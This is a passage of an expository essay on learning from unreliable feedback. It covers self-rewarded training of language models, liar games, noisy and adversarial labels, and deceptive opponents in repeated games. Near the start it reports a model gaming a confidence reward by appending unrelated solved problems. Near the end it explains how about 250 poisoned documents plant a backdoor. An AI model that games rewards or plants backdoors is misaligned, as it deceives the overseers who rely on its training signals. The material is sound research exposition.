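where the sum runs over all V tokens. The reward is the average over the whole solution. If all tokens are equally likely, the measure is 0. With four tokens, probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% give 0.05, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08.

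The table compares versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, before and after training on 7,500 mathematics problems. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the last two columns are for programming tests.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
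| Confidence | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding confidence worked almost as well on mathematics as rewarding correct answers. It worked better on programming, although none of these versions of the model trained on programming problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding every step of a solution, rather than only the final answer, encourages the model to explain its reasoning more fully.

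Training on this reward could also make the model much less accurate. In one experiment, a fixed copy of the original model measured the confidence of the solutions. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to end its answers with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The copy gave this added text a high confidence score, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model being trained also measured the confidence, so that the measurement changed as the model did.

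*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines whether the gains from raising a model's average confidence last, and proposes a more selective reward. This reward compares the model's most and least certain steps separately, and compares each solution with others to the same problem. All of these methods depend on the model being more confident when it is correct, since a model that is most confident when it is wrong would learn to repeat its mistakes.

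### Finding labels that fit together

A learner can also look for consistency across many questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximization. It gives a model a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for the labels that maximise

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

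Mutual predictability is high when the model can confidently predict each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. Labelling every claim "true" would make the labels easy to predict, so the method penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same question "true".

The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total improves, and occasionally keeps one that makes the total worse to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

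This method worked as well as training on the correct labels on tests of mathematical correctness and common misconceptions. It beat training on human annotators' labels at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. It also guessed which of two blog posts a man had written with 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people.

Wen and colleagues then used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies, and trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet on the resulting preferences. On average, it scored similarly to an assistant trained on human labels. It did better on conversation and safety, and worse on mathematics and programming.

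Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make the method fail. They generated pairs of poems and always labelled the one that mentioned the sun as better. The model did no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem didn't include this preference. A few examples labelled by someone who knew the rule would have supplied the missing information.

According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), methods like this succeed when the original model is already a good approximation of the process that generates the correct data. The paper also notes that the whole procedure isn't really unsupervised, since the model first learned from a large amount of human text. Like the card player who knows the original order of the pack, the model gets no feedback on its guesses but already has a lot of information.

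### Why random rewards can help

A reward decided by a coin toss has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it carries no information about which answers are right. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) still found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers that the model often gave raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any solution that put its answer in the requested format raised it by 13.8.

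These rewards usually did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. When Shao and colleagues tried majority-vote training on ten models, it also consistently helped the Qwen models but often failed to help the others. Zuo and colleagues' results for Llama were more encouraging.

Some of the difference may come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's unusual tendency to write Python code in its solutions, even though it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It wrote code in 65% of its solutions and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the others. During training with random rewards, the share of solutions containing code eventually rose to about 95%.

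To test whether the code was responsible, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose by 15 points, about 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

The researchers trace the effect to a safeguard called clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model. Random rewards push the model in no particular direction on average, but clipping treats some changes differently from others. In their account, this favours behaviour the model is already likely to produce. Strengthening that behaviour helps only if it is already good. When they removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and scores went up or down by chance.

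Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They agree that clipping makes a model's output less varied, but found that reducing variety isn't enough to improve its answers. They propose that strong models benefit because few of their solutions are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

A third possibility is that the model had seen the test before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random and other uninformative rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data was collected, Shao and colleagues found that rewards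 not based on correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues saw large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They studied versions of an OLMo model saved at different points in its original training. Early versions barely improved even when the researchers rewarded correct answers. Later versions improved when correct answers were rewarded, but not when rewards were random. Once the original training had moved on to more specialised material, random rewards could also produce large gains.

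Chen and colleagues' explanation doesn't fully account for this either. Mao and colleagues took versions of the model from just before and just after this change in material and trained both on the same solutions with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the solutions, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Both were rewarded by chance for the same number of mistakes, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

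Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. A version of the model that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning. Without the instruction, it never scored above 23%. The model can't have learned to solve any particular problem from these prompts, but the instruction may have brought out useful habits that training then made more common.

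### Existing ability or new ability?

Much of the evidence suggests that these methods mainly bring out what a model can already do. Prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one sentence about Python gave it most of the benefit that random rewards did. Wen and colleagues' method failed when the model had no relevant concept to draw on.

Some of the gains may not be improvements in reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence as a reward. Most of the papers reported scores before training that were well below the same models' scores in standard tests. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did when tested properly. Training may have taught these models to use the right answer format, which a better prompt could also have done.

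Zuo and colleagues' results call for similar caution. Before training, one small model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. This small gap suggests that something other than the difficulty of the mathematics was limiting its accuracy. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072, so it may often have reached the limit before giving an answer. After training, these solutions averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. On the hardest problems, where finishing sooner would help less, accuracy rose to 39.2%.

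Other results are harder to explain this way. Zuo and colleagues' models did better than their own earlier votes, and training on one test improved their scores on others. Zhao and colleagues' model got better at programming after practising only mathematics. Practice like this may make a model reliable at a method it rarely used successfully before. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on definition, but the added reliability would matter to anyone using the model.

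A more decisive test would use new problems that a model had failed to solve in thousands of attempts, with good prompts and enough space. If the model could solve them after training without outside feedback, it would be hard to say that it had the ability all along. A majority vote could not reward the right answers at the start, because the model would not have produced them. The model would have to work up to these problems by practising on easier ones.

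The largest gains from random rewards also depended on outside feedback. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, the best of 16 training runs raised a model's accuracy from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. The researchers could identify the best run because they had the correct answers. A model training alone could not have selected it.

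## How much lying can a learner tolerate, and can it find out who lies?

The researchers who picked the best of 16 training runs could rely on their list of correct answers. Much outside feedback is less reliable because the person providing it may make false statements, whereas the seller of the closed box left things out but never lied.

The mathematician Stanisław Ulam posed a simple version of this problem in his 1976 autobiography. One person thinks of a number between one and a million, and another tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. If every answer is true, 20 questions are enough, because each one can halve the remaining numbers and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Ulam asked how many questions it would take if the first person could lie once or twice. Alfréd Rényi had described a similar game in 1961, as Pelc (2002) notes in the survey *Searching games with errors*.

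If one answer may be a lie, the questioner could ask every question twice, and a third time when the two answers differ. This takes at most 41 questions, but the best strategy takes 25.

Counting shows why 24 questions can't be enough. The answers to q questions form a string of yeses and noes, and there are 2^q possible strings. For any given number, the answerer can produce q + 1 of them, by telling the truth throughout or by lying in one of q places. If two numbers could lead to the same string, the questioner couldn't tell them apart, so a strategy that always finds one of n numbers needs

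n × (q + 1) ≤ 2^q

With a million numbers and 24 questions, the left side is 25 million and the right side is about 16.8 million. With 25 questions, the two sides are 26 million and about 33.6 million.

Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, describe a strategy that needs only 25 questions. The questioner uses the first 20 to ask for the number's binary digits. One number, the front-runner, then fits all the answers, and 20 others fit all but one. The questioner next asks whether the number is the front-runner or one of 11 of the others. If the answer is no, ten candidates remain, and whichever is correct, the answerer has already used the one lie. The last four answers must therefore be true, and four true answers can tell 16 candidates apart. If the answer is yes, the questioner asks whether the number is the front-runner or one of four of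 the 11, and continues in the same way.

Spencer's *LIAR!* (2003) gives the same kind of bound for any number of lies. With up to two lies, each number can produce 1 + q + q(q − 1)/2 strings of answers to q questions, so a million numbers require at least 29 questions. Sometimes the questioner needs more questions than the bound. With three numbers and one lie, for example, the bound is four, but the questioner needs five.

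The questioner can sometimes choose all the questions in advance. The mathematics site Theorem of the Day describes how to find a number from 0 to 15 with seven questions, even if one answer is a lie. The questioner can ask for the number's four binary digits, a, b, c and d, and then whether each of the sums a + b + c, a + b + d and a + c + d is odd. A lie about a makes all three sums disagree with the digits, a lie about b affects only the first two, and a lie about a sum affects only that sum. Each of the seven possible lies produces a different pattern of disagreements, so the questioner can identify and correct it.

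A learner can also profit from knowing a limit on lying. *A Path Guessing Game with Wagering* (Pendergrass, 2009) discusses a game in which an oracle makes a series of statements and a gambler bets at even odds on whether each one will be a lie. If the gambler knows that at most one of ten statements will be a lie, she can guarantee turning $1 into about $93, which is 2¹⁰ divided by the 11 ways of lying at most once. She first bets nine-elevenths of her dollar that the oracle will tell the truth. If it lies, she has 18 cents left, but she knows the other nine statements will be true, and doubling 18 cents nine times gives about $93. If it tells the truth, she has $1.82 and bets in a similar way on the next statement.

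### What fraction of the answers can be lies?

In *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, Spencer and Winkler (1992) let the number of lies grow with the number of questions and found that the fraction of lies a questioner can tolerate depends on the exact rules.

| Limit on the liar | The questioner can win if the fraction is |
|---|---|
| Lies never exceed the fraction at any point in the game | Below 1/2 |
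| Lies don't exceed the fraction of all answers by the end | Below 1/3 |
| The same, but the liar sees every question before answering any | Below 1/4 |

Below these thresholds, the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of n, so squaring the number of possibilities roughly doubles the number of questions. Above them, no number of questions is enough unless there are very few possibilities. *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 2004) also shows that exactly at the thresholds, the questioner loses at 1/2 and 1/3 but can still win at 1/4, where the number of questions grows in proportion to n.

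The 1/3 limit comes from a strategy that lets a liar keep at least two of three numbers possible. Suppose there are 300 questions and up to 100 lies. Any yes-or-no question puts at least two of the three numbers on the same side. The liar gives the answer that fits those two, so each answer is false for at most one number. If 101 answers are false for one number, the questioner can rule it out, but that leaves at most 199 answers that can be false for the other two. The liar can then choose which of the two each remaining answer is false for, and keep the total for each at 100 or below. At least two numbers are therefore still possible after the last question.

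Dhagat and colleagues give a simple strategy that works when less than 1/3 of the answers are lies. The questioner repeatedly halves the range, asking whether the number is in the left half and, if the answer is no, whether it is in the right half. Two noes contradict the earlier answer that put the number in this range, so the questioner discards all three answers and returns to the previous range. At least one of the three must be a lie, so the liar has to use a lie to waste three questions, and eventually runs out of lies. Finding one number among a million takes about 60 questions if up to 10% of the answers are lies and about 400 if up to 30% are.

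A liar who sees all the questions before answering has an extra advantage. With 100 possible numbers, a question can separate at most 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs, which it does by splitting the numbers 50–50. Some two numbers must therefore have different true answers to at most about half of the questions. If the liar picks one of these numbers and lies on half of the questions that separate it from the other, the answers fit both numbers equally well. This requires lying on at most about a quarter of all questions.

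The strictest rule limits the share of lies at every point in the game, so the liar can't tell them all at the start. Under a 40% limit, the first two answers must be true. If the limit applied only to the whole game, the first 40 answers out of 100 could all be lies.

Even when the questioner can't find the exact number, the answers may still narrow the possibilities to a short list. Pelc cites a proof by Borgstrom and Kosaraju that this can be done whenever fewer than half of the answers are lies. The length of the list doesn't depend on how many numbers there were to begin with.

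### Errors that happen at random

These limits apply to a liar who chooses when to lie. A teacher who gives wrong answers at random, with a fixed probability r, does much less damage. When the teacher says yes, the likelihood ratio for yes being correct is (1 − r)/r. This ratio is 9 if r is 10% and 1/9 if r is 90%, and both are equally informative once the learner knows to expect lies. A teacher who always lies is as useful as one who never does, because the learner can reverse every answer. If r is 50%, the ratio is 1 and the answers give the learner no information.

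The randomness matters in this last case. Pelc mentions an old puzzle about a city whose people alternate between telling the truth and lying. They are also wrong half the time, but a learner can ask one of them a question with a known answer and then work out which of that person's later answers will be true.

Rényi calculated how many randomly chosen questions it takes to find one of n numbers when errors are random. For large n, the number is about

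log₂ n / (1 − I(r)), where I(r) = r log₂(1/r) + (1 − r) log₂(1/(1 − r))

Finding an unknown number among a million takes about 38 questions when a random 10% of the answers are wrong and 686 when a random 40% are. A liar who could choose which 40% of the answers to falsify would prevent the learner from identifying the number.

Random errors have a similar effect on learning from examples. Suppose 60% of a user's messages are spam, and a program wants to know whether spam or legitimate mail is more common. If someone labels each message and gets it wrong a quarter of the time, 55% of the labels will be "spam" (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). The gap between this figure and one half has shrunk from 10 points to 5. In general, random errors multiply the gap by 1 − 2r. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with one over its square, so errors multiply the data needed by about

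1/(1 − 2r)²

| Error rate | Share of labels that are "spam" | Data needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 1 |
| 10% | 58% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 55% | 4 times |
| 40% | 52% | 25 times |
| 45% | 51% | 100 times |
| 50% | 50% | No amount is enough |
| 90% | 42% | 1.6 times |
| 100% | 40% | 1 |

The last two rows assume the learner knows that most of the labels are wrong.

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) applies this reasoning to a learner choosing between many rules. In its example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers from the results of past searches, some of which missed hidden goods. If a fraction r of the results are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with that fraction of them. A rule that is wrong about a fraction d of travellers disagrees with r + d(1 − 2r) of the results, which is more than r whenever r is below one half. With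 enough examples, the official can therefore pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest results, without knowing the error rate, as long as it is below one half.

Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can take too much computation, though Angluin and Laird gave a fast method for one important class of rules. Their result also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. That assumption fails if searches always miss goods hidden in hollow shoes, and the official will then wrongly learn to treat people with hollow shoes as innocent.

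### Errors chosen by an adversary

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied the worst case. Each example has a probability β of coming from an adversary, who knows the correct rule and can see what the learner is doing. The rest are correct and drawn at random. Kearns and Li proved that for almost any class of rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate below e if β is at least

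e / (1 + e)

To see why, suppose a spam filter can already classify everything except one newsletter, which makes up 10% of all messages and is always worded the same way. The filter receives 1,100 examples. Of these, 1,000 are genuine, including 100 correctly labelled copies of the newsletter. An adversary supplies the other 100, all copies of the newsletter with the wrong label. Whether the newsletter is actually spam or legitimate, the filter sees 100 copies labelled "spam" and 100 labelled "legitimate".

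The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the likelihood ratio between the two is always 1. Whichever label the filter gives the newsletter, it misclassifies 10% of messages in one of the worlds. The adversary needed only one example in 11, which is 0.1/1.1. In general, genuine copies of the newsletter make up (1 − β)e of the examples, and setting this equal to β gives the formula β = e/(1 + e). The filter could toss a coin for each copy, but it would misclassify 5% of messages on average in both worlds.

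More data can't remove this limit. If an adversary controls 20% of the examples, the same argument rules out guaranteeing an error rate below 25%. Random errors in one label out of 11, by contrast, would only increase the data needed by about half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient learning methods can reach any desired accuracy despite random errors, as long as the rate of those errors is clearly below one half. When an adversary corrupts the examples, the learner's error rate can't be guaranteed to fall much below the share corrupted.

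Kearns and Li also showed that, for some classes of rules, fast and simple methods tolerate as much malicious error as any method could. They found that learners can tolerate more errors if they see both positive and negative examples. For example, a learner that sees only sentences presented as valid has no negative examples to help it detect an invalid one inserted by an adversary.

### When most of the data are false

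If more than half of the data may be false, a learner usually can't settle on one answer. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) showed that the learner can often still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. They call this list-decodable learning.

Suppose a biologist receives 1,000 reported weights for one species of bird. Only 200 are genuine, and they cluster around 10 grams. Someone made up the other 800, placing 200 each around 20, 30, 40 and 50 grams. All five clusters look equally convincing, so any single estimate could be badly wrong. But the biologist can list all five averages and be sure that one is close to the truth.

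The list can be short because the biologist knows that at least 20% of the data are genuine. Any plausible average needs a cluster of at least 200 weights around it, and at most five such clusters can fit without overlapping. If only 1% of the data were genuine, the list might need about 100 entries. The method requires the genuine data to be fairly close together, but the false data can take any values.

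The learner can then pick out the right answer with a little trusted data, meaning observations it has independent reason to believe. If the biologist catches one bird and it weighs 10.8 grams, the 10-gram cluster must be the genuine one. The 200 weights in that cluster give a much better estimate of the average than the single bird would. If two clusters were only half a gram apart, the biologist might have to weigh many birds to choose between them, but choosing wrongly would matter less. False weights close to the genuine ones would be hard to remove, but they could shift the average only slightly.

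### Working out who is lying

So far, the learner has tried to find the truth without identifying which source is responsible for the errors. When several sources answer the same questions, it can estimate how reliable each source is by comparing their answers, even if it is never told which answers are correct.

Suppose three advisers answer a long series of yes-or-no questions. Anna and Ben agree on 74% of them, Anna and Carl on 34%, and Ben and Carl on 38%. Define an adviser's skill s as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that it is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If their errors are independent, and each is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no, then for any two advisers

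2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = s₁ × s₂

This gives 0.48 for Anna and Ben, −0.32 for Anna and Carl, and −0.24 for Ben and Carl. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of Anna's skill, 0.64. If her skill is 0.8, she is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carl 30%.

Two advisers wouldn't have been enough to work out how often each is right. If Anna and Ben agree on 74% of questions, Anna may be right 90% of the time and Ben 80%, but Anna could also be right every time and Ben 74% of the time.

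Once the learner has these estimates, it can use them to combine the advisers' answers. If Anna says yes while Ben and Carl say no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds of yes are 9 × 1/4 × 7/3, or 5.25 to 1. Carl's "no" raises the odds of yes because he is usually wrong.

However, Anna's skill could also be −0.8, since this has the same square. She would then be right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Carl 70%. In this mirror-image solution, every correct answer is the opposite of what the learner thought, and the liars and truth-tellers swap places. Both solutions give every possible pattern of answers the same probability, so asking more questions of the same kind can't separate them. The learner needs some other information:

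- One question with a known answer may be enough. If the answer is yes, and Anna and Ben say yes while Carl says no, this is 84 times as likely under the first solution (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) as under the second (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3).
- The learner may know roughly how often the correct answer is yes. If it should be 70% of the time, a solution in which it is 30% of the time must be the wrong one.
- The questions may be logically connected. If an honest adviser at a monte table says that the queen isn't on the left, isn't in the middle and is on the right, reversing all three answers would put one queen in two places.
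- The learner may be willing to assume that most advisers are right more often than not. This is a common assumption, but it gives exactly the wrong result when most of them are liars.

Collusion can make things worse. Suppose Ben now copies all of Carl's answers, so both are right 30% of the time. They agree with each other on every question and with Anna on 34%. The same calculation gives Ben and Carl a skill of either 1 or −1. A learner who trusts the majority will conclude that Ben and Carl are always right and that Anna is right only 34% of the time. The calculation fails because it assumes that Ben and Carl answer independently, so it explains their agreement by their accuracy alone. Onlookers at a monte table make the same mistake when they take the shills for strangers to one another.

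### A teacher of unknown honesty

Questions with known answers are especially useful when there is only one teacher. In *Parameter Learning from Stochastic Teachers and Stochastic Compulsive Liars*, Raghunath, Oommen and Kuipers studied a program that searches for an unknown point between 0 and 1. After each guess, the teacher tells it to go higher or lower. The advice is right with a fixed probability p, but the program doesn't know p, or even whether p is above one half.

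The program begins by guessing numbers between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2. The target is between 0 and 1, so a mostly honest teacher should usually say "higher" for the first group and "lower" for the second. If the teacher usually says the opposite, the program reverses all later advice. It then divides the interval from 0 to 1 into three parts and guesses repeatedly in each to estimate whether the target is to the left of that part, to the right of it or inside it. It discards at least one part and repeats the process with what remains.

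In one set of experiments, the target was 0.9123. The program's final estimates, averaged over 50 runs, were correct to three decimal places for every level of teacher accuracy shown, from 10% to 90%. The program approached the target about as quickly with a teacher who was right 10% of the time as with one who was right 80%.

The number of test questions needed depends on how close the teacher is to guessing. If an honest teacher is right 90% of the time and a lying one 10%, three correct answers in a row favour honesty by 729 to 1. If the rates are 55% and 45%, reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes roughly 230 questions on average.

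Raghunath and colleagues assume that the teacher's honesty stays the same and that test questions don't affect it. A hostile teacher who recognised the test questions could answer them honestly and lie afterwards.

### When belief and trust support each other

Many people can't test their news sources with questions they already know the answers to. In *Interpretive Blindness*, Asher and Hunter (2021) argue that this can make some facts impossible to learn. Their learner can't observe events directly. It judges a report partly by how much it trusts the source, and it judges the source partly by its reports.

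In their example, the learner considers two hypotheses about a source and starts by giving the first a probability of 60%. Each report the learner hears has an 80% chance of occurring under the first hypothesis and a 20% chance under the second. Because each report is four times as likely under the first hypothesis, that hypothesis's probability rises to 86% after one report, 96% after two and 99% after three.

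Asher and Hunter point out that the source can cause this just by repeating itself. A source that has made a claim once is likely to repeat it whether or not it is trustworthy, so a careful learner would give the repetition a likelihood ratio close to 1. The learner in the example instead counts the same evidence several times, as people may well do.

Asher and Hunter's main result also assumes that the learner treats its source as complete. The learner takes anything the source doesn't mention to be probably false, much as the language models did with partial lists. As its trust in the source approaches certainty, the learner gives less and less weight to facts that appear only elsewhere. They proved that the learner then can't learn any hypothesis whose evidence comes entirely from other sources, a condition they call interpretive blindness.

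Adopting general standards for judging sources, such as whether their predictions come true, may not end the learner's blindness, because some sources respond to every challenge, including challenges to their own reliability. If a fact-checker contradicts such a source, it attacks the fact-checker, and if someone defends the fact-checker's methods, it attacks those too. Asher and Hunter call these sources argumentatively complete, and prove that a learner who relies on one stays blind even with several levels of standards.

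They also imagine someone trying to talk the learner out of its beliefs. The learner accepts a new view of its sources only if it has no argument against that view. Its favourite source always supplies another argument eventually, so no strategy is sure to persuade the learner. An observer may not even be able to confirm that the learner is blind, because the learner could always change its mind after the persuader's next argument.

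Asher and Hunter think the weakest assumption is that the learner must reject any view it has an argument against. A learner could give less weight to arguments from a source that always defends itself, especially one that also claims to be complete. An untrustworthy source would produce such defences just as readily as a trustworthy one, so they shouldn't make the learner trust the source much more.

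Asher and Hunter (2022), in *When learning becomes impossible*, add an algorithm that chooses what the learner reads. If the algorithm keeps selecting material that strengthens the learner's trust, the learner becomes blind even if it doesn't choose its own sources. They suspect that real social media algorithms work this way, but say they have no proof. Their evidence that blindness is common is anecdotal, and includes people who denied having Covid while dying of it. They do prove that blindness can happen to a learner that follows their rules consistently.

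A learner who could observe events even occasionally would be better off. If a source predicts that a shop will close on Friday, the learner can go there on Saturday. If the shop is open, the source can offer an excuse, but the learner no longer depends entirely on testimony.

### Poisoned training data

Language models also learn mostly from testimony, as text that their developers can't fully check. Someone who can add text to the training data can try to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

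Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data, although Kearns and Li's bound might suggest that an attacker needs to control a certain share. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

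This is consistent with the bound. In the spam example, the adversary had to match the number of genuine newsletters because those were correctly labeled. A trigger that never appears in ordinary text has no genuine examples to match. The share of inputs it affects, e, is close to zero, and so is e/(1 + e). Adding more ordinary text gives the model no evidence about how to respond to the trigger. For the same reason, a developer could test a poisoned model on many trusted examples and find nothing wrong if none contained the trigger.

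Clean data can even help an attack. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that some poisoned data had little effect on small models when used alone, but created a backdoor when they added clean, contrasting data. The models may have learned from the contrast when to behave normally and when not to.

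## What can an opponent that adapts do to a learner?

An adaptive opponent chooses its next move after seeing what the learner has done, so it can teach the learner a habit and then exploit it. For example, a pool shark plays badly until a stranger agrees to play for money, then plays well. The stranger loses by assuming that the earlier games show how well the shark will play in later ones. Someone who plants false documents in training data usually can't adapt in this way, because they have to plant them before the model starts learning from them.

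### Leading a learner that trusts the record

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies deception against learners that consider only how often the opponent has made each move. The simplest of these learners picks whichever action would have earned the most against all the opponent's past moves. This works very well if the moves are random draws from a fixed distribution.

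One of their games amounts to guessing which hand holds a coin. The learner wins a point from the opponent for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess. It can also pass, which earns it a tiny amount and takes nothing from the opponent. The learner breaks ties in the order left, right, pass. The opponent alternates between right and left.

| Round | Past total for "left" | Past total for "right" | Past total for passing | Learner's choice | Coin | Opponent's gain |
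|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left | Right | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | Just above 0 | Right | Left | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Just above 0 | Pass | Right | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | Just above 0 | Right | Left | 1 |

Rounds 3 and 4 then repeat until the game ends. After 1,000 rounds the opponent has won 501 points, while a learner that always passed would have lost nothing. This learner's choice can reverse after a single round, unlike the running average in Orabona's guessing game.

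To measure what deception adds, Ahmadi and colleagues compare a deceptive opponent with one that announces a fixed strategy and sticks to it. The strategy can be random, such as "left 60% of the time", and the learner responds as well as it can. Economists call the most that such an opponent can earn per round the Stackelberg value. The deception bonus is how much more an opponent can earn over the whole game by playing the best sequence of moves against a particular learner than by earning the Stackelberg value every round. In the coin game the Stackelberg value is 0, because announcing a preference for one hand tells the learner where to guess. Alternating is the best sequence and earns 501 points over 1,000 rounds, so the bonus is 501 points.

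In some games, the opponent can't gain a bonus. In one, the opponent would earn 10 points a round if the learner chose a certain action, but another action is better for the learner whatever the opponent does. The opponent can't tempt the learner away from that better action with any sequence of moves.

Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in randomly generated games. On average, it was much larger in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, than in games where the players' payoffs were unrelated. The researchers suggest that deception adds little when both players can do well from the same outcome.

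Finding the best deceptive sequence can be very hard. In one game with five possible moves, the opponent earns nothing before round 12,901. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Guaranteeing even a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, such as a hundredth, is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games.

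This result gives learners little protection in simple games. When the opponent has only two moves, a program can find the best sequence for 1,000 rounds by checking about half a million combinations of move counts. An opponent can also do a lot of damage without finding the best sequence.

### Choosing at random

An opponent can make any learner whose next choice is predictable do much worse than it would have by repeating a single action. Hartline gives a short proof for payoffs of 0 and 1. In each round, the opponent predicts the learner's action, makes that action pay 0 and makes every other action pay 1. The learner never earns anything, while at least one action would have earned a point in at least half the rounds if chosen every time.

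The usual defence is to randomise, and exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights, is a standard way to do it. Every action starts with a weight of 1, and the learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies every action's weight by

(1 + ε)^u

where u is what that action earned or would have earned, from 0 to 1, and ε is the learning rate.

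Suppose the learner in the coin game can no longer pass, and scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. With ε set to 1, it doubles the weight of whichever guess was right.

| Round | Weight of "left" | Weight of "right" | Chance of guessing left | Coin | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Right | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | Left | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | Right | 1/2 |
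| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1/3 | Left | 1/3 |

The learner expects 1⅔ points from these four rounds. Always guessing left would earn 2, and the learner that trusts the record would earn 0.

Over 1,000 rounds this learner would average about 417 points, still well below the 500 from a fixed guess, because a learning rate of 1 makes it react too strongly to each round. For k actions and T rounds, Hartline's recommended rate is √(ln k / T), or 0.026 here. The learner then averages about 497 points. With this rate, its expected regret is never more than

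2√(T ln k)

which is about 53 points in this game. The opponent can know the algorithm and every past guess, as long as it can't predict the random draw. But a low rate also makes the learner slower to notice a real pattern. If the coin were always in the right hand, a learner with a rate of 1 would guess right 97% of the time after five rounds, while one with a rate of 0.026 would need about 130.

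The choices have to be properly random, because someone who picks whatever feels random may have habits that an opponent can detect. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) tested a way of prompting language models to choose actions with the intended probabilities. The method helped a model defend against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs that had access to every past move.

### What low regret leaves out

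Regret takes the opponent's moves as given. If the learner had acted differently, though, an adaptive opponent might have done so too.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give an extreme example. The opponent looks only at the learner's first move. If that move is A, the learner loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, and if it is B, the learner never loses anything. A learner that starts with A has zero regret, because both actions give the same loss in each round. Yet it would have lost nothing by starting with B.

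Policy regret is the learner's loss minus what it would have lost by playing the best fixed action throughout, with the opponent reacting to that action. In the example, a learner that starts with A has a policy regret of T − 1. No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory, because it can't know which first move the opponent will punish.

Minimising ordinary regret can encourage bad behaviour. If a learner finds an action that provokes the opponent into giving every action a loss of 1, it can repeat that action forever without adding to its regret. Arora and colleagues describe such a learner as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

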